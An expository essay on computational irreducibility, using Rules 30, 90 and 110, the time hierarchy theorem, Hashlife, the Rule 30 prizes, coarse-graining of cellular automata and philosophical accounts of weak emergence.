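# Computational irreducibility and the limits of explaining complex systems

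## What does it mean to say a system has no shortcut?

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running the process takes. Such a method, where one exists, is called a *shortcut*. An idealised planet's orbit has one, since a formula gives the planet's position on any date without calculating its positions in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram arrived at the concept of irreducibility in the early 1980s through experiments with very simple computer programs, but the question of whether a shortcut exists also arises for storms, markets and large neural networks. Discussions of such systems often confuse whether anyone can predict them with whether anyone can explain them. The simple programs make it easiest to see why these questions differ.

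### Two rules and one black cell

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step by one fixed rule, which depends only on nearby cells. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the middle cell's next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The eight resulting colours, read as a binary number, give the rule its name.

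Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012) gives the example of a pupil who wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the pupils beside her is wearing one now. Rule 30 uses a slightly different formula, left XOR (centre OR right). If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black; if the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when both are white. Here are the first rows of both, starting from a single black cell.

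| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 | Centre cell of Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 | 1 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each black cell flips the two cells diagonally below it, and two flips cancel. A cell is therefore black exactly when the number of downward zigzag paths to it from the first black cell is odd. A path to row t with k steps right and t − k steps left can take those steps in any order, so the number of paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the entry in row t and place k of Pascal's triangle. A nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas implies that C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary digits of k lines up with a 1 in the binary digits of t.

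Row 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000 in binary. The cell reached by 576 steps right and 999,424 steps left has k = 576, or 1001000000. Both of its 1s line up with 1s in the row number, so the cell is black. For k = 577, the last digit is a 1 where the row number has a 0, so the cell is white. The test compares twenty digits, while drawing every row down to this one would mean colouring about a trillion cells.

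The derivation fails for Rule 30 because the rule uses OR. In arithmetic where only odd and even matter, "centre OR right" equals centre + right + centre × right. Because of the product, the combined effect of two adjacent black cells is no longer the sum of their separate effects, so counting paths doesn't work. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) compares Rules 90 and 30 when both start from two black cells with one white cell between them. The middle cell stays white for ever under Rule 90 but turns black at the third step under Rule 30.

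Formulas can predict some of the Rule 30 pattern. The colours repeat along any diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge, and *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives digit tests for such diagonals. On the eighth diagonal, counting the edge as the first, the colour in row n is the parity of C(n+10, 14) + C(n+1, 9) + C(n, 16), which repeats every 32 rows. But the periods grow without limit as the diagonals go deeper, and the centre cell of row n sits on diagonal n + 1, so each new cell of the centre column needs a new diagonal's formula. Nersissian distinguishes the work of using a formula from the work of finding it, and a formula saves no work overall if it takes as long to find as the pattern takes to draw.

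Nobody has a formula like Rule 90's for the centre column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on). Wolfram (2019) offered prizes for answers to questions about it in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*. Condrey's proof shows that the column never settles permanently on one colour, but leaves open whether it ever falls into a longer repeating cycle.

### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram recalls in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that he tried for a long time, mostly without success, to compute the cells of Rule 30 directly, and that this failure first suggested irreducibility to him. A failed search is by itself weak evidence that no shortcut exists. The argument for a deeper obstacle had appeared earlier and depends on the idea of a universal machine.

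A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a head that moves along a tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, writes another in its place and moves, following a finite table of instructions. A *universal* Turing machine can reproduce the computation of any other Turing machine, given a coded description of that machine and its input. Other kinds of system can also be universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation from a suitable starting state. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, is universal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal.

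Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that a shortcut is possible when the predictor can perform more sophisticated computations than the system it predicts. But a predictor is itself a physical system, and Wolfram expected that no physical system can compute more than a universal computer can. No predictor can therefore perform more sophisticated computations than a system that is already universal, so the only way to find that system's outcome is to simulate it or watch it. Wolfram suggested that this might be the usual case in physics, with the solvable textbook problems as the exceptions.

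The argument has a gap, because a universal system need not be hard to predict from every starting state. Universality means that for any computation, some starting state will carry it out. A universal computer can also run a program that prints the same digit forever, which is easy to predict. The irreducibility of the Rule 30 pattern would be a fact about one starting state, a single black cell, so a proof that Rule 30 is universal would not settle it. Wolfram also did not think universality was necessary for irreducibility. In the 1985 paper, he expected irreducibility in many chaotic systems that may not be universal.

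The 2002 book fills this gap with the *principle of computational equivalence*, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform computations of equivalent sophistication. If so, a scientist's brain or computer has no general advantage over a turbulent stream or Rule 30, and irreducibility should occur nearly everywhere that behaviour looks complicated. The principle is a conjecture. Its key phrases, "obviously simple" and "equivalent sophistication", have no agreed mathematical definition, so it is hard to say what a proof would look like. Wolfram considers the possibility that some unfamiliar regularity keeps Rule 30 from being universal, and also reports one class of systems that look complex but have shortcuts. He suspects that such systems are very rare, but this is a judgement from experience with many computer experiments, not a proven result.

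### How much less work is "less"?

To compare a shortcut with a simulation, theorists ask how the number of steps each takes grows with the length of the input. They ignore constant factors, because an engineer can always build a machine that does in one step what another does in two. A program that uses a big table to compute Rule 30 ten rows at a time is faster only by a constant factor, so it doesn't count as a shortcut here.

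When the question is "what colour is this cell in row t?", the input is mainly the number t, written in digits. A million takes twenty binary digits and a billion takes thirty. The work of the Rule 90 test grows roughly with the number of digits. Simulation has to compute all t rows, and each added binary digit doubles t, so its work grows exponentially with the number of digits.

A method can also fall between those extremes. The automaton updates a whole row at once, but an ordinary sequential computer updates one cell at a time and needs on the order of t² updates to reach row t. A method that found the centre cell of Rule 30 in about t steps would be much faster than that, but still far slower than the digit test for Rule 90. It would be a shortcut compared with the computer but not with the automaton, which also takes t steps. Claims that a system is irreducible often leave the comparison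 unstated.

*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) tries to make irreducibility precise by considering the intermediate results that a computation must produce. Let T be the time that the fastest machine needs to write out all the states of a process from the first to the nth. The process is irreducible if every machine that computes the nth state must, on the way, produce a series of intermediate results from which one can recover each earlier state in a time of the order of T/n. This captures well the intuition that any method ends up going through the steps. Zwirn rejects two simpler definitions. "There is no formula" means nothing until someone lists the operations a formula may use. Requiring every method to reproduce the exact states in order would let a method count as a shortcut even if it passed through thinly disguised versions of them. Zwirn's definition is demanding because it covers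 every possible machine, and Zwirn notes that a rigorous proof is still missing even for Rule 110.

### Speed, length and knowledge of the start

People who call a system unpredictable may mean that there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it step by step, that the outcome has no shorter description, or that nobody knows the starting state precisely enough. Simple examples show that these are separate claims.

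The usual measure of description is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The choice of programming language matters little, because a program written in one language can run in another with the addition of an interpreter of fixed length. An object is *incompressible* if it has no description much shorter than itself. Most strings of 0s and 1s are incompressible because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

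The first million cells of Rule 30's centre column have a tiny description. It consists of the rule, the single black cell, an instruction to read off the middle, and the number one million. Yet the known ways of getting from that description to the millionth cell amount to running the rule. Wolfram makes the point explicitly, with Rule 30 as the example: a compressed description does not bring a shortcut with it unless one can also get from the description to the behaviour quickly. (The time needed to produce an object from its shortest description has a name of its own, *logical depth*.)

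A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, but a program that contains the record can look up the 700,000th toss without computing anything. The Rule 30 column is the opposite case, because it has a short description but no known shortcut for computing it. Both can reasonably be called "random", since both pass the usual statistical tests, but the word doesn't distinguish between a sequence that is long to describe and one that is slow to compute.

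A short description may also exist even when finding it is infeasible. In *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems*, Wolfram (1985) suspected that someone who saw only the centre column could not recover the rule by any feasible computation. The column would look incompressible to that person, even though a short rule generates it.

The same paper uses a third kind of system to isolate the effect of not knowing the starting state exactly. The rule is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. In binary, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so removing the first thousand digits of the starting number gives the state after a thousand steps, which is a perfect shortcut. But if we measure only the first fifty digits of the start, we can't predict where the number will be after fifty steps, because any error doubles at each step. This growth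 of small differences defines chaos. More precise measurement would let us predict further ahead with the doubling rule, but it wouldn't help with Rule 30 started from one black cell, where the start is known exactly and the only difficulty is the computation.

### Prediction, description and explanation

Predicting a system means working out a later state before the system reaches it, or at least with less work than the system takes. Describing its behaviour means giving a specification from which someone could reproduce that behaviour, however long it took. Explanation is harder to define, but it must at least answer a question about why the system behaves one way and not another, and much depends on which question is asked.

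In Rule 90, for instance, the middle cell is white in every row after the first black cell because the starting row is symmetrical and the rule treats left and right alike. The middle cell's two neighbours therefore always match, and two matching neighbours make a white cell. This explains infinitely many cells without computing any of them. Some features of Rule 30 can be explained in the same way. The second cell from its right-hand edge alternates forever between black and white (the table shows 1, 0, 1, 0). This happens because the cell on the edge is always black, so the OR in the rule always gives 1 there, and an XOR with 1 reverses the colour of the cell diagonally above and to the left, which is the previous cell in the sequence.

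Wolfram concludes from irreducibility that there can be no easy theory for almost any behaviour that seems complex. That conclusion is fair if a theory has to give the outcome by formula, but too strong if a theory may instead account for particular features of the behaviour, as the argument about the alternating cells does. The 1985 paper itself acknowledged that some questions about irreducible systems have easier answers. It is harder to explain a single detail with no known pattern, such as why the centre cell of row 1,000,000 in Rule 30 has its colour. A simulation gives the colour and a complete record of the cell updates that led to it. Whether that record explains the colour or only documents it depends on what one thinks an explanation must do.

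## Has any system been proved to have no shortcut?

Mathematicians have proved that some systems have no substantial shortcut that works for every program or starting state. Nobody has proved that the Rule 30 pattern, which grows from one particular start, has no substantial shortcut. The proofs go back to an argument about programs that never stop, which Alan Turing published in 1936.

### The halting problem, with a deadline

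Some programs stop, and others run forever. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, which will happen. If a program H could do this, somebody could use it to write a contrary program. The contrary program would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H answered "stops", the contrary program would loop forever; otherwise it would stop. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H cannot exist.

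Turing's theorem means that no method can answer some questions about the unlimited future of a universal system, which can include whether a given pattern will ever appear. Simulation doesn't settle this, because a pattern that is absent from the first billion rows may appear in the next one. But anyone can find the colour of a given cell in row t by running the system for t rows. Irreducibility concerns whether there is a quicker way. Turing's theorem leaves that open, but a version of his argument with a time limit settles it.

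This version is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which dates from the 1960s. It implies that a machine with somewhat more time can solve problems that no machine can solve with less. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of problems that take at most about n² log² n steps but cannot be solved in n², where n is the length of the input. (Log n is roughly the number of binary digits in n. For an input of a million symbols it is 20, so log² n is 400.)

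We can get such a problem by limiting the contrary program to n² log² n steps. It receives the text of a program p, padded with meaningless symbols to length n, and runs p on that same padded text. If p answers yes or no within the limit, the contrary program gives the opposite answer. No p can give all the same answers as the contrary program in only about n² steps. Imitating another program step by step multiplies the number of steps by about log n, so imitating such a p would take about n² log n steps. With enough padding, that is within the limit, so the contrary program would reach p's answer and give the opposite one.

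The gap in the theorem has to be bigger than a constant factor, because any long computation can be sped up by a constant factor. The *linear speed-up theorem* states that if a machine solves a problem in f(n) steps, then for any fraction ε > 0, another machine solves it in εf(n) + n steps. The faster machine uses a larger alphabet, in which one symbol stands for a block of the old ones, and a larger table of instructions, so it does many old steps in a few new ones. The extra n is the time it needs to read the input. Computing Rule 30 ten rows at a time works the same way. So if "irreducible" means that no faster method exists at all, no long computation is irreducible.

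Changing the design of a machine can speed up a computation by more than a constant factor. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps to check whether a word of length n reads the same backwards, while a machine with two tapes needs only about n. But a one-tape machine can simulate any machine with more tapes in at most about the square of the time, so extra tapes can at best reduce the time to about its square root.

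### Why a universal machine has no general shortcut

Zwirn and Delahaye combine these facts into a proof about universal machines. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Choose an efficient universal machine U. When another machine needs t steps for a computation, U needs about t log t steps to reproduce it.
2. By the hierarchy theorem, there is a problem that some machine M solves in slightly more than n² log n steps, but that no machine solves in n².
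3. Given M's program, U solves the same problem in slightly more than n² log² n steps.
4. Suppose that a rival machine always produced the same output as U, but was faster by a factor that grows more quickly than log² n. Given M's program, it would solve the problem in about n² steps.
5. Step 2 excludes this, so there is no such rival.

The gap described by "slightly" can be as small as the argument requires. Zwirn and Delahaye begin their sketch with the wider gap between n² and n² log² n, which would give a limit of log³ n once the overhead of imitation is included. Starting from the narrower gap gives the log² n limit they state.

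For an input of a million symbols, n² is a trillion, and the proof implies that a rival could be at most a few hundred times faster, ignoring constants. This is close to what Wolfram's 1985 argument predicted for universal systems. But the theorem applies only to a rival that must match U on every program. If U is running a program that draws Rule 90, for example, the digit test gives the result almost at once. The problem in step 2 is also artificial, built to defeat every fast program, and the proof gives no way to tell whether a natural process resembles it.

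### One run is never irreducible

The fastest program for finding the colour of Rule 30's centre cell in row 1,000,000 is either "print black" or "print white", even if nobody knows which. For any finite list of rows, a program can look up the answers in a stored table. Irreducibility therefore has to be a claim about an infinite set of questions, such as the colour of the centre cell in row n for every n, and about single programs that answer all of them.

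For the same reason, irreducibility can't be defined by how hard each state is to produce. Zwirn and Delahaye considered calling an automaton irreducible if its states have great logical depth, meaning that even the shortest programs that produce them take a long time to run. But the centre cell is always either black or white, and neither colour has great logical depth. They concluded that irreducibility must lie in how successive states are related.

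The definition they settled on is an earlier version of the one in *Explaining Emergence*, and it also requires intermediate results from which one can quickly recover each earlier state. An *enumerator* is a program that writes out every state in turn, and T(n) is the time the fastest one takes to reach the nth state. The 2011 version has a stricter standard for "quickly", requiring a single fixed decoder to recover each state in negligible time compared with T(n)/n, the fastest enumerator's average time per state.

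The decoder is there to detect programs that compute the same states in a different form. For instance, reversing all the colours in Rule 30 gives Rule 135 (MathWorld, *Rule 30*). A program could start Rule 135 from one white cell on a black background, run it for n rows and reverse the colours of the last row. It would produce the correct row of Rule 30 without writing any of the earlier ones, but it would save no work.

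Zwirn and Delahaye prove that an irreducible process in their sense has no shortcut. They interrupt any rival program each time it writes one of its intermediate items, so that the decoder can recover the corresponding state. This turns the rival program into an enumerator. The n interruptions together add negligible time compared with T(n), and no enumerator takes substantially less than T(n), so the uninterrupted program cannot have taken substantially less either.

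The proof assumes that a fastest enumerator exists, which Zwirn (2013) acknowledges in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* is not always true. Manuel Blum constructed problems for which every program is much slower than some other program. Such problems are artificial, and Zwirn sets them aside. For cellular automata like Rule 30 the assumption is safe, because writing out n rows, each two cells longer than the last, takes on the order of n² steps, and so does simulation.

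In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye left it as an open problem to prove that any explicit example satisfies the definition. Their candidates included Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and 2ⁿ written in decimal. The last is a poor candidate because one can square 2ⁿ to get 2²ⁿ and so skip most of the powers in between, as Zwirn's 2013 paper points out for powers of 3.

The mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard proposes a different formalisation in *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023), which treats a computation as a path through states. If getting from X to Y takes at least n steps, and getting from Y to Z takes at least m, the whole computation is irreducible when getting from X to Z takes at least n + m steps. If it can be done in fewer, there is a shortcut. This expresses the idea neatly, but the underlying definition compares machines on one fixed input.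 Read literally, it makes almost every long computation reducible, because a machine that just prints the answer takes fewer steps.

### Rule 110

Among the 256 simplest automata, Rule 110 is the one with theorems about its difficulty. A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes how to make this rule carry out any computation. A compiler turns a Turing machine and its tape into a starting row made of a central pattern, a pattern that repeats forever to the left, and another that repeats forever to the right. Localised structures then move through the row and compute by colliding.

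In Cook's original construction, the number of rows Rule 110 needed to simulate a Turing machine grew exponentially with the number of steps the machine took. This matters for irreducibility because if Rule 110 takes 2ᵗ rows to do what a Turing machine does in t steps, anyone who knows the machine can run it directly and get the result exponentially faster. A universal system this inefficient could therefore have huge shortcuts in the runs where it simulates a Turing machine.

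Neary and Woods closed most of this gap in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006). Cook's construction uses an intermediate system, the cyclic tag system, which edits a string of symbols by a repeating list of rules. As Neary (2008) explains, the exponential slowdown arose when cyclic tag systems simulated Turing machines, and he and Woods reduced it to a polynomial one, meaning a fixed power of t. By the figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Rule 110 may still need on the order of t² log t rows to simulate t steps of the Turing machine.

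The hierarchy theorem and a polynomial slowdown together show that Rule 110 has no general digit test like that of Rule 90. Suppose such a test worked from every starting row, in a time that grew only as a power of the length of its input, including the digits of the row number. Some problems can be solved in 2ⁿ steps but not in any fixed power of n. If one of them is encoded in Rule 110, the answer appears in a row whose number is some power of 2ⁿ, which takes only a multiple of n digits to write. The digit test would then find the answer in a time that is a power of n, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The argument fails with Cook's original slowdown, because the row number would have around 2ⁿ digits.

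Neary and Woods drew a different conclusion, about computers with many processors. Some long calculations take much less time when the work is divided. Half a million processors can add a million numbers in twenty rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Rule 90 can be divided in the same way from any starting row, because each later cell depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain starting cells are black.

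Neary and Woods proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a single computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input length. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a procedure that is easy to divide among processors. So if many processors could predict Rule 110 in a time that grows only as a power of log t, they could solve every problem in P about that quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P are inherently sequential, meaning that they can't be sped up this much by adding processors, but nobody has proved it. If such problems exist, Rule 110 has no parallel shortcut of this kind.

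Writers sometimes claim more than these results prove. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), for example, concludes from the universality of Rule 110 that finding a cell in row N requires simulating each step in sequence "without shortcuts". Neither universality nor P-completeness implies this, since a parallel method that needed √N rounds instead of N would be compatible with both. The theorems also concern exact prediction from the worst starting rows. They don't rule out fast prediction from many other rows, or coarse-graining, which doesn't predict the exact cells.

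### Huge shortcuts inside a universal system

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. The Game of Life is universal, so no method can speed up all its patterns dramatically. Yet Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, can run many of them for trillions of steps on an ordinary computer.

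Hashlife relies on influence travelling at most one cell per step. An 8 × 8 square of cells therefore determines its central 4 × 4 square two steps later, whatever lies outside, and a 16 × 16 square determines its central 8 × 8 square four steps later. Each doubling of the square's side doubles the number of steps the algorithm can jump ahead. The algorithm computes the result for a large square by combining results for smaller, overlapping ones, and it stores every result in a table. When a square with the same contents appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, the algorithm looks up the stored result.

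A glider gun is a pattern that sends out a small moving shape every thirty steps. Its history repeats the same few squares, so doubling the number of steps adds only a little new work. This shortcut is of the same order as the digit test for Rule 90, and nobody had to discover a formula for it. On a disordered pattern, where large squares rarely recur, Hashlife's table fills with entries that never get used, and the algorithm can be slower than plain simulation.

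### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019, Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column of Rule 30: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least on the order of n steps of work. *Rule 30*, a page on the amateur mathematics site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, listed all three as open in October 2026. MathWorld's entry, which cites work from August 2026, describes the prizes and reports no solution.

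Mathematicians have made the most progress on periodicity. Wolfram's computations show no repetition in the first billion cells. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that two columns cannot both become periodic. For neighbouring columns, the proof uses the fact that in Rule 30 the colours in two adjacent columns determine the column to their left. If both repeated from some row onwards, the column to their left would repeat with the same period from the same row, and so would every column beyond it. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than a full period after that row, so it would have to stay white forever. Instead, the edge of the pattern eventually reaches it and turns it black.

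The argument needs two columns, and nobody has made it work with one. Condrey ruled out a centre column that settles on one colour, with help from the AI model Claude Opus 5 on drafting, scripts and references. The next case, a column that ends up alternating between black and white, is still open. The left of the pattern also has a region of regular stripes, whose boundary moves away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per row, with irregular fluctuations. Wolfram thinks it unlikely that a huge fluctuation will ever carry the stripes across the centre column, but knows no way to rule it out.

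There is only numerical evidence that black and white cells occur equally often. The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white ones. A billion tosses of a fair coin would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. Numerical evidence can mislead even when there is a lot of it. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below n is too high in every case anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some n below 10³¹⁷. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had thought it would always be too high.

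Only the question about work bears directly on irreducibility. Wolfram expects that someone could do slightly better than the n² cell updates of plain simulation, because only a tiny fraction of all conceivable square patches of cells can occur in the pattern. Hashlife exploits this kind of repetition. His attempts to predict the column with neural networks and statistical tests failed. If the column turned out to be periodic, that would settle the question, because a program could find the nth cell by dividing n by the period and looking up the remainder.

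Proving that there is no shortcut requires excluding every possible program, including those that rely on mathematics nobody has thought of yet. The hierarchy theorem does this by constructing a problem on which every fast program gives at least one wrong answer, but Rule 30 started from a single cell was not constructed that way. Wolfram notes that almost all the explicit lower bounds mathematicians have found for particular computations are very weak, amounting to little more than the time needed to read the input. For the millionth cell of the centre column, reading the input takes about twenty steps, while direct simulation takes on the order of a trillion.

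## What can still be predicted when exact answers are given up?

Nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of a particular cell in row 1,000,000 of Rule 30. But if each cell in the first row is randomly black or white with equal probability, a short proof shows that about half the cells in row 1,000,000 will be black.

Suppose we colour each cell in the first row by tossing a fair coin. Each cell in the next row is its left neighbour XOR (centre OR right). The left neighbour is equally likely to be black or white whatever colours the other two have, so the new cell is also equally likely to be black or white. This step relies on the left neighbour being independent of the other two, because a fair cell XORed with a copy of itself is always white.

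To apply the argument to the next row, we have to check that the new cells are independent of each other. Take N adjacent new cells, which depend on N + 2 cells in the row above, and fix the colours of the two rightmost cells above. Each new cell, from right to left, then depends on one more cell above, and flipping that cell flips the new one. The 2ᴺ ways of colouring the remaining cells above therefore give 2ᴺ different colourings of the new cells, all equally likely. So every later row is as random as the first. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026) state the result for individual cells in *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*.

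For about 95% of random starts, a stretch of a million cells in row 1,000,000 therefore contains between 499,000 and 501,000 black ones. Finding the colour of any one of those cells still takes a simulation, as far as anyone knows.

The proof describes random rows as a group, and individual rows can be exceptions. A completely white first row, for example, stays white forever. The proof therefore doesn't cover the start from a single black cell. For that start, nobody has a formula even for the number of black cells in each row. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz have one for Rule 22, which turns a cell black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black. Row m contains 2ᵏ black cells if m is even and 3 × 2ᵏ if m is odd, where k is the number of 1s in the binary digits of m/2, rounded down. Row 1,000,000 therefore has 128 black cells.

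### Replacing blocks with single cells

Counting black cells is one way to discard detail. Another is *coarse-graining*, which replaces a detailed description with a less detailed one that follows a rule of its own. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for coarse-grainings of all 256 elementary rules and published the results in 2004. Their paper *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives a fuller account.

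1. Cut the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a map that turns each possible block into a single coarse cell. It must merge some blocks, so that information is lost.
3. Look for a coarse rule that makes two routes agree. One route runs the original automaton for N steps and then applies the map. The other applies the map first and then runs the coarse rule for one step.

The two routes must give exactly the same coarse row from every starting row. If they do, anyone interested only in the coarse row can discard the details at the start.

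Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if all three cells above it are black, or if the middle one is white and exactly one of the outer two is black. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all its cells were black. Three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells in the row above, so a solid black region loses one cell from each end at every step. A block is therefore black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black three steps earlier. This means the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black.

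In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld reported that they could coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. The other sixteen were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their mirror images and colour reversals. The search was limited because the number of possible maps to two colours grows from 65,534 for blocks of four cells to about 3 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven.

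In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) got further by building each map one block at a time and abandoning it at the first contradiction. They checked every way of coarse-graining one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the sixteen rules, though nobody has proved that none exist for those rules.

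### Does the coarse description say anything worth knowing?

A valid coarse-graining can be useful. In Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, black cells are cars that move right whenever the space in front is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld mapped pairs of cells to three colours according to whether they held no cars, one or two. The coarse picture shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams without tracking individual cars, which is roughly what a driver wants from a traffic report. (Rule 184 is fairly easy to predict anyway.)

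The coarse version of Rule 146 is less informative, because soon almost none of its blocks are black, while the underlying cells keep changing in complicated ways. From a random start, one block in eight is solid black. After three steps the proportion is one in 512, and after thirty it is about one in 10¹⁹.

Rule 110 is the most important case here because it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld found two kinds of coarse-graining for it. One merges only blocks whose differences have no effect later on. With blocks of twelve cells, this eliminates 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks, but the coarse automaton is as complex as the original. The other kind discards differences that do affect the future, and it reduces Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white. It maps the five-cell block white, black, white, black, white to black and every other five-cell block to white. Under Rule 110,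 that first block can appear only in the starting row, so the coarse row is white from the first step onwards.

For Rule 110, this predicts only that one pattern of five cells will never appear again. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledged that the prediction was trivial, but some later accounts left this out. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), for example, describes the coarse-grained Rule 110 as "a much simpler predictable system".

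Rule 30 cannot be reduced even in this trivial way. A rule reduces to Rule 0 only if some block eventually stops occurring, and the argument about random starts shows that every block keeps occurring in Rule 30. The same is true of the other fifteen rules for which no coarse-graining was found, because in each of them flipping one particular outer neighbour always flips the new cell. These rules may still have a more informative coarse-graining that nobody has found.

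Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that larger blocks would eventually work for these rules too. The table that gives the next state of a seven-cell block has over two million entries, yet a short program can generate all of them from the original eight-entry rule. A table with this much structure should be easier to simplify than a random one. When they tested thousands of artificial rules, the proportion they could coarse-grain approached 100% as the tables became more structured. This is good evidence about typical rules, but not about Rule 30, whose XOR structure is unusual.

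Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a less trivial universal example, a fourteen-colour automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its coarse version has four colours and a rule that never changes any cell. It records which of three kinds of persistent structure occupies each place and leaves out the more complicated activity around them. The original design left some entries of the rule table unspecified, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in.

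Other researchers have looked for a measure that separates informative coarse-grainings from empty ones. Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, developed tools for identifying coarse-grainings that express an automaton's dynamics well, and tried them on the Game of Life. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The all-white version of Rule 110 scores zero on any such measure after the first step, because a row that is always white gives no information.

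### Weak emergence

Philosophers have used irreducibility to define *emergence*, in which a whole system has a feature that seems new and unpredictable even to someone who understands the parts. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) describes how Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that emergence reflects temporary ignorance, which better theories will remove. But many phenomena in biology and economics still seem emergent despite great progress in physics and chemistry.

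Mark Bedau suggested a reason in 1997. He called a phenomenon *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the behaviour of its parts only by simulation, which means working through their interactions step by step. Whether the simulation also explains the phenomenon is a separate question. The motion of a ball in a pinball machine apparently qualifies, while that of an ideal pendulum doesn't, because a formula gives the pendulum's position at any time. Bedau argued that the ball's path is computationally irreducible, so future mathematicians couldn't find such a formula for it.

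Bedau's definition allows any degree of disorder in the result. Philippe Huneman added the requirement that the system show stable regularities at a higher level. Coarse-graining shows how a system could meet both conditions, since the behavior of individual cells could be irreducible while blocks of cells follow a simple rule.

### How much prediction does irreducibility rule out?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility cannot support these definitions, because it rules out only perfect prediction. If irreducibility is defined by the halting problem, it rules out a single method that works for every program and input, but different methods could still each work for many of them. If it is defined by how computing time grows, it may not limit prediction over short periods. In his example of two programs that count dividing bacteria, the one that is far slower in the long run is faster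 for the first ten generations. If it is defined by the difficulty of finding an exact answer, an approximate answer may still be easy to find. For example, one can find a reasonably short route through a hundred towns even if finding the shortest is infeasible.

He then points out that scientists never predict perfectly. Various scores measure how good their predictions are, including the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score uses the squared difference between that number and the probability the forecaster gave. These squares are added up for each forecast, and the totals are averaged over all forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. A forecaster who is right on six days out of ten scores 0.48 if she claims 60% confidence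 each time, but a worse 0.66 if she claims 90%.

This leaves Bedau with a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means that no one can predict the system perfectly, every physical system is emergent and the term "emergent" distinguishes nothing, but if it means that no one can predict the system well, irreducibility doesn't establish that a system is unpredictable. Bedau later proposed that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by the amount of simulation a derivation requires. Hovda conceded that this amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. Rates of growth depend much less on such choices, but they give little information about short runs.

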